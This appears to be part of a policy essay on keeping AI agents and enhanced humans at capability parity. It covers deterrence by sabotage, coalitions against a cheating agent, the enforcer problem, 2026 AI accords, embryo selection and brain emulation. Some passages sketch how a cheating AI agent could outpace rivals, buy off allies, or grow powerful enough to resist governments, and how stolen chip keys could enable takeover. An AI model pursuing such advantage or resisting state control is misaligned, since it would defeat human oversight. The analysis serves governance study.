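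Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about attacks on a power grid, which are rare and easy to recognise, but AI research changes every week. Claude's estimated share of leading Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and it would be hard to say when in that period a foreign government should have acted.

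MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a cheat's capability doubled every three months while the others' doubled every year, saboteurs would have to destroy three-quarters of the cheat's progress, for as long as the contest lasted, to hold it to the others' pace. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

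An attack can also push a state to continue its project in secret. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that this made Saddam Hussein more committed to a bomb and led to the secret programme that inspectors later missed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on. They think MAIM would still help, because hardening data centres against attack uses up money and effort, and a state that hardened them while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

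If delay isn't enough to deter, states would have to threaten worse, up to strikes on targets that have nothing to do with AI. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat works only on governments that already believe in it, so one that doesn't might carry on until the attacks began. The paper does not settle whether this would make nuclear war more likely than an open race would.

MAIM seems much more credible as a description of what frightened states might do than as a way to enforce a precise limit. Two states might use it to prevent a very large, visible bid for dominance, but they would be very unlikely to bomb each other for exceeding a 10% tolerance.

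Some researchers at RAND, an American think tank, propose ways to reduce the need for such threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. More resilient countries could safely tolerate a larger lead, which would give them longer to respond. An article in Lawfare goes further and predicts that AI capabilities will spread so quickly that being first will bring little lasting reward. If so, most breaches would not need a drastic response.

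### Nine against one

An alliance of the weaker agents could also act as the enforcer. Suppose nine agents with a capability of 1 face a cheat with a capability of 3. If each agent's power is proportional to its capability, the alliance outweighs the cheat 9 to 3. If power grows with the square of capability, the two sides are equal, since 9 × 1² = 3² = 9.

More generally, suppose each agent's power is C^s. The table also shows what happens if each of the nine independently has a 70% chance of joining the fight, and how long the cheat in the speed-limit example would take to match all nine.

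| s | The cheat's power | Allies needed to outweigh it | Chance that enough join | Time until the cheat matches all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 97% | Nearly 13 months |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 6 | 73% | Over 8 months |
| 2 | 9 | More than 9 | 0% | About 6 months |

Nobody has measured s for AI agents, and it probably varies with the task. For work that divides easily, such as checking millions of computers for a known flaw, s should be close to 1. It would be much higher where only the best idea counts, because nine agents that cannot find the weakness in a network may do no better than one.

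By contrast, numbers matter more than quality in the engineer Frederick Lanchester's 1916 model of combat. If everyone on each side can attack at once, a side's strength is the quality of its members multiplied by the square of their number. The nine would then have a strength of 81 against the cheat's 3. But if the cheat could run six copies of itself, its strength would be 3 × 36 = 108, and it would win unless the others made copies too.

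Each ally would also prefer to let the others do the fighting. When s is 1, the cheat has to persuade six of the nine to stay out before it is as strong as the remaining three. When s is 2, a single defection gives it the advantage, so it could offer that defector a great deal. The allies could reduce this risk by committing in advance, for example by giving a neutral body control of some of their chips to use against whoever broke the agreement.

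States have organised such coalitions, though rarely as equals. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition of dozens of countries took five and a half months to begin its attack. The United States, which was far stronger than Iraq, led the coalition.

### The enforcer problem

If the weaker agents can't be relied on to combine, someone stronger has to keep order. That creates a problem for parity:

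1. Under parity, no agent is more than 1 + d times as capable as any other.
2. A cheat will be further ahead than that by the time anyone responds.
3. An enforcer that acts alone has to be able to overpower the cheat, so it must be stronger still.
4. The enforcer therefore exceeds the limit that it imposes on everyone else.

With a tolerance of 10% and a response lag of three months, a cheat that started at the top of the permitted range would be about 1.85 times as capable as the weakest agent by the time of the response. The enforcer would need to be more capable than that from the start, and a second enforcer could watch the first only if it were more capable still. Enforcing parity this way therefore requires exempting any enforcer from it.

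The nuclear order has much the same structure. The five recognised nuclear powers can also veto any punishment by the UN Security Council, and the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. The IAEA declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until 15 months later.

The third step of the argument is the weakest, because an enforcer need not be stronger in every way. A police officer can arrest a much stronger man because other officers, courts and prisons support the arrest. An enforcer that controlled the supply of chips might restrain an agent far cleverer than itself, at least until the agent found another supply. This would preserve parity of capability among the agents but not equality of power, since the enforcer could still decide which agents were allowed to run.

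The extreme case is a singleton, which Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton's members might differ greatly and pursue their own aims. A machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

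A singleton could even arise without a ruler. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that outsiders eventually gain by adopting it. If the code became universal and directed enough of the world's behaviour, he would count that as a singleton. A parity agreement could spread similarly if its members traded and shared research only with agents that passed inspection. If nobody could ever break the agreement, it would be at least close to a singleton on his broad definition.

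Nick Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not emerge eventually, and that a good one could prevent arms races. A bad singleton would be much worse than a bad state, because people could not flee to a better-run neighbour and no outside power could intervene. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last forever. Supporters of parity want many independent agents partly to avoid that outcome.

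Bostrom gives a reason to accept some central control in an earlier paper, "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagines competition favouring minds that do nothing but work, until beings that enjoy art, play or friendship have disappeared, perhaps along with consciousness. He argues that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this, by changing which traits succeed. Parity would not be enough, because equally capable agents can still compete in ways that gradually eliminate everything they value.

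Supporters can make the enforcer less dangerous by narrowing its powers, for example by letting it only switch off chips that exceed a limit. They could also divide control of the switch among the members, but no voting threshold would prevent both abuse and the protection of cheats. If a shutdown needed approval from seven of ten members, four could protect a cheat by refusing, and seven could combine to shut down the other three. Requiring nine approvals would make abuse harder, but two members could then protect a cheat, and one of them could be the cheat itself if it had a vote.

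Limits built into hardware would need fewer decisions once they were in place. For example, a chip's design could automatically prevent it from joining a cluster above a certain size. But someone has to write the rule and tighten it as algorithms improve, and whoever can change the rule holds the power that the hardware was supposed to remove. Anyone who stole the keys to the world's AI chips would also be well placed to take over.

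The enforcer problem is less severe within one country because governments already have power over AI companies through courts, police and control of electricity supplies. This could change if a company's systems became powerful enough to resist the state, or if officials used their control over AI to escape elections and courts.

### The arrangements of 2026

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

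The accord sets no limit on capability and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start".

David Karpf (2026) had objected to self-policing two weeks earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he responded to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and backs the inspections with large fines. He expects evaluators without such backing either to take far better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect or to be outmatched by the people they are checking. His example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

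Karpf is right about authority, as Gyges was about METR. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself fits the September essay better than the November one, in which Amodei asks for federal legislation with compulsory evaluators. Karpf would probably still object to a company helping to write the law that governs it. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves a larger gap because it doesn't name an enforcer and, as Constantin notes, doesn't specify a penalty for breaking the limits.

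Competition law makes it risky for companies to fill that gap themselves. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that cheap bids would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI pact would have a better motive, but it would still be an agreement among rivals to hold back a product.

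Shared safety tests are less likely to raise antitrust problems than a shared speed limit. The US Justice Department can review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private parties could still sue. A law that imposed the limit directly would be much safer for the companies and would also cover developers that refused to join a pact.

An American law would still not cover other countries. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

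The United States and China have also made some progress. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help prevent the false alarms that worry Arnold, because a government that saw something suspicious could ask about it before acting. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. The two governments have not announced a shared limit, or what either would do if the other broke one.

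## Parity among enhanced human minds

Some supporters of parity hope many human minds will improve side by side, through drugs, genetic selection or brain implants. The six premises apply to people as well as to machines. For now enhancements are weak, so nobody can use them to get very far ahead.

### Drugs and implants

Many North American college students take prescription stimulants as study aids. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials on healthy adults. A dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations, or about three points on an IQ scale. Modafinil, a treatment for sleep disorders, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect.

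People who take stimulants may overestimate the benefits. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control, even though participants thought they had done better on the drug. Memory may be a partial exception, since according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, both methylphenidate and amphetamine can help people remember what they studied if enough time passes before the test.

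Stimulants may even make people worse at hard problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. On stimulants, people put in more effort but made worse choices. Those who scored above average on a placebo tended to score below average on methylphenidate, so the drug narrowed the gaps between people, partly by making the best performers worse.

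Brain implants mostly restore lost abilities. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A 2018 experiment came closer to enhancement, improving memory by about 35% in people who already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy. Neither experiment made a healthy person smarter, and few surgeons would operate on a healthy person's brain for such an uncertain gain.

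### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and reads their DNA. It then gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants, and the parents implant the embryo with the best score. The expected gain in IQ over an average embryo is roughly:

gain = 15 × √(v/2) × m

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by 2 because siblings vary less than strangers. m is how far the best of n random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so a thousand embryos would only about double the gain from ten.

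Better scores help more, and the published estimates differ mainly in how good they take the score to be:

| Estimate | Share of variation explained (v) | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Equivalent to 50% | 11.5 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | About 3 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 7.2 points |

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, anticipated a test that did not yet exist. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, compares a gain of 11.5 IQ points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos using the polygenic scores available at the time. They expected a gain of 2.5 points with five embryos, a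 typical number for one round of IVF.

The newest figure comes from Nucleus, which sells the test. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but this is the difference between the best and worst of ten embryos, about twice what parents gain by choosing the best embryo over an average one. Nobody has followed children born after such a choice. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, a finding the company is appealing.

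Nucleus checked its model on about 40,000 siblings, which answers a common criticism that scores often work less well within families than between strangers. A sceptical geneticist's simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 6 points from ten embryos, so an average of 7.2 is probably not far off. But any one child could differ greatly from the average. Karavani and colleagues worked through a favourable case in which the selected child of average parents has an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

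### Leads that take generations

The second premise is much easier to satisfy for people than for software. Nobody can copy a gifted adult, and a child takes about 25 years to become a researcher. Enhanced people might discover better enhancements, but this feedback would be slow, and others could buy the same treatments in the meantime.

Marriage also spreads an advantage. Suppose a family selects the best of ten embryos in every generation, gains 7.2 points each time, and its children marry people from families that never select. A child inherits on average half of the selecting parent's genetic lead:

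next lead = (current lead ÷ 2) + 7.2

The selecting families' lead would be 7.2 points in the first generation, 10.8 in the second and 12.6 in the third, and would never exceed 14.4. If these families married only each other, their lead would reach 36 points after five generations. That would take well over a century, so other people would have plenty of time to notice a closed caste moving ahead.

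Iterated embryo selection could be much faster. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those into new embryos and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less, so ten rounds could take about five years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the page cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth by that method.

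Even then, the children would need two decades to grow up. That would give rivals time to discover the programme, but they could not enhance children already born in the same way. A country that discovered a rival's programme when the first children were five would be at least five years behind with its own. Sparrow's *Enhancement and obsolescence* raises a related worry about an "enhanced rat race", which depends partly on whether people can update their enhancements. If they can't, a rule that made everyone born in 2050 equal would still leave them all behind people born with better enhancements in 2060.

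The sixth premise is easier too. A person with an IQ of 160 sleeps, needs money and has to obey the police, so an ordinary state can enforce a limit without enhancing its own officers. This wouldn't help against a state that ran the programme itself. Some breaches are also hard to reverse. A stimulant wears off and a surgeon can switch off an implant, but nobody can undo the genetic enhancement of a living person, who in any case did nothing wrong. The law could punish the parents or the clinic, but the advantage would remain.

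### Testing bodies and reading records

IQ tests are too noisy to enforce a limit on individuals. The same critic of embryo selection notes that one person's scores on tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the gain Nucleus predicts. People can also score low on purpose. Evaluators could detect an average difference of 7.2 points between selected and unselected children with about 70 in each group, but they would learn nothing about any particular child.

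Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the enhancement itself. Urine tests can detect recent stimulant use, and a scan can find an implant. Embryo selection leaves no such trace, because a selected child has an ordinary mixture of the parents' genes. Even without selection, one child in ten would rank first among ten embryos from the same parents. Inspectors would need the clinic's private medical records to prove that selection took place.

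Checking people for enhancements can conflict with privacy rights that machines do not clearly have. Few people would say that inspecting an AI company violates the AI's privacy. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the right to private life by keeping the DNA of two people who had not been convicted of a crime. A US law passed that year generally bars employers and health insurers from demanding genetic information. The US Supreme Court allowed random drug tests of school athletes in 1995, but in 1997 it struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test.

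People can also get around national bans. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that embryo scoring is already available in some countries, and patients may not have to travel to get it. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that couples in Britain, where clinics may not choose embryos this way, were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking.

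Demand for embryo screening is strong enough to make evasion likely. Parents are paying up to $50,000 for tests that include IQ, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by UC Davis. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

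### When holding people back helps others

Parents buy embryo screening tests partly to help their children compete. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses screening companies of pressing them to do so. If the advantage is purely positional, any child who gains it does so at other children's expense.

In "Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods" (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift examined levelling down, which means making some people worse off to bring them closer to the rest. Critics of equality often object that levelling down helps nobody, but positional goods are an exception. If a degree gets people jobs because few others have one, taking some education away from the best educated makes everyone else's education worth more.

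Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, explains that the argument requires only that we care how well off people are in absolute terms, not that we value equality for its own sake. He disputes, however, whether the usual examples are positional. He also points out that levelling down health would presumably mean limiting health care rather than making people ill. Levelling down enhancement would similarly mean withholding a treatment, which is much easier to defend than damaging a mind.

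Allen Buchanan argues in "Enhancement and the Ethics of Development" (2008) that enhancements can make whole societies more productive, as literacy and computers did. He worries that poor people will get them too late, and proposes spreading them faster. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, accept that a purely positional enhancement would waste effort, since everyone would spend money just to stay level. But they think most mental abilities are also valuable in themselves and help society solve shared problems.

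### Two drugs

Suppose 100 students compete for ten places at a medical school. They start with equal chances, and a place is worth 100 points of well-being. A drug's side effects reduce each user's well-being by 1 point, and only 20 students can afford the drug. It raises their chance of a place from 10% to 30%, so they take six of the places, and the chance for each of the other 80 falls to 5%.

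The first version of the drug affects only exam rank. The second also makes its users better medical researchers, and each user who wins a place brings everyone benefits worth 0.5 points. A student who can't afford either drug could expect:

| Policy | Drug that only raises rank | Drug that also speeds research |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may take it | 10 | 10 |
| Only those who can pay take it | 5 | 8 |
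| Everyone gets it free | 9 | 14 |

Brighouse and Swift's reasoning fits the first drug. A ban doubles the poorer student's prospects, and free access is slightly worse than a ban because every student suffers side effects and nobody moves up. Buchanan's reply fits the second drug, where free access is clearly best. If each enhanced researcher brought everyone 1 point instead of 0.5, even unequal access would give the poorer student 11 points, more than a ban would.

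Bostrom and Sandberg argue that an enhancer may be cheating if school is a competition for grades, but the same pill may be useful if the purpose of school is learning. Chess already distinguishes between competition and other settings. Its international federation follows WADA's rules, which ban modafinil and methylphenidate only in competition. Such a rule would be harder to apply to exams, because a drug that improves memory might help mostly during weeks of revision and have left the body by exam day.

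No such separation is possible with genes, because a person has the same genome in the exam and the laboratory. Wider access to embryo selection would not produce parity either. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from Karavani's team, the scores work considerably worse in non-European populations, so free tests for everyone would help some groups more than others. At $50,000 each, tests for the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost $180 billion, not including IVF. Prices should fall, but for some time any advantage will probably go to families that are already well off. That is a good reason to improve and subsidise the tests. A ban might leave the gap just as wide if rich families could evade it by sending a file abroad.

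### Minds run on computers

A whole-brain emulation would be a person's mind running on a computer. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate its cells closely enough to reproduce how the person thinks. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

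In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the firing of every neuron at normal speed would take about 10^18 operations a second. One mind would need around 1,000 H100 chips and 1.4 megawatts of power, so the hidden project of 10,000 chips described earlier could run ten. If the software became 2.5 times as efficient every year, the same chips could run about 1,000 minds after five years.

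Emulated people would have few of the features that make human parity easier. Marriage would not spread a lead to everyone else, and an owner could copy the best researcher instead of waiting 25 years for another. Running the copies at ten times normal speed would produce a decade of work in a year. If the copies worked on improving emulation, each advance would speed up the next, which could push the exponent in the growth law above 1.

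Inspectors could at least count the chips used to run emulated people, a check they don't have for drugs or embryos. But an emulated person might have the same claim to privacy as anyone else, and checking the software could mean reading their memories. Enforcement would be harder still. Pausing an illegal copy and restarting it later would be gentler than deleting it, but someone who never agreed to be copied may still lose years of contact with friends and family. If an owner broke the limit by making 1,000 copies, the regulator would have to decide what to do with them, even though none of the copies had broken a rule.
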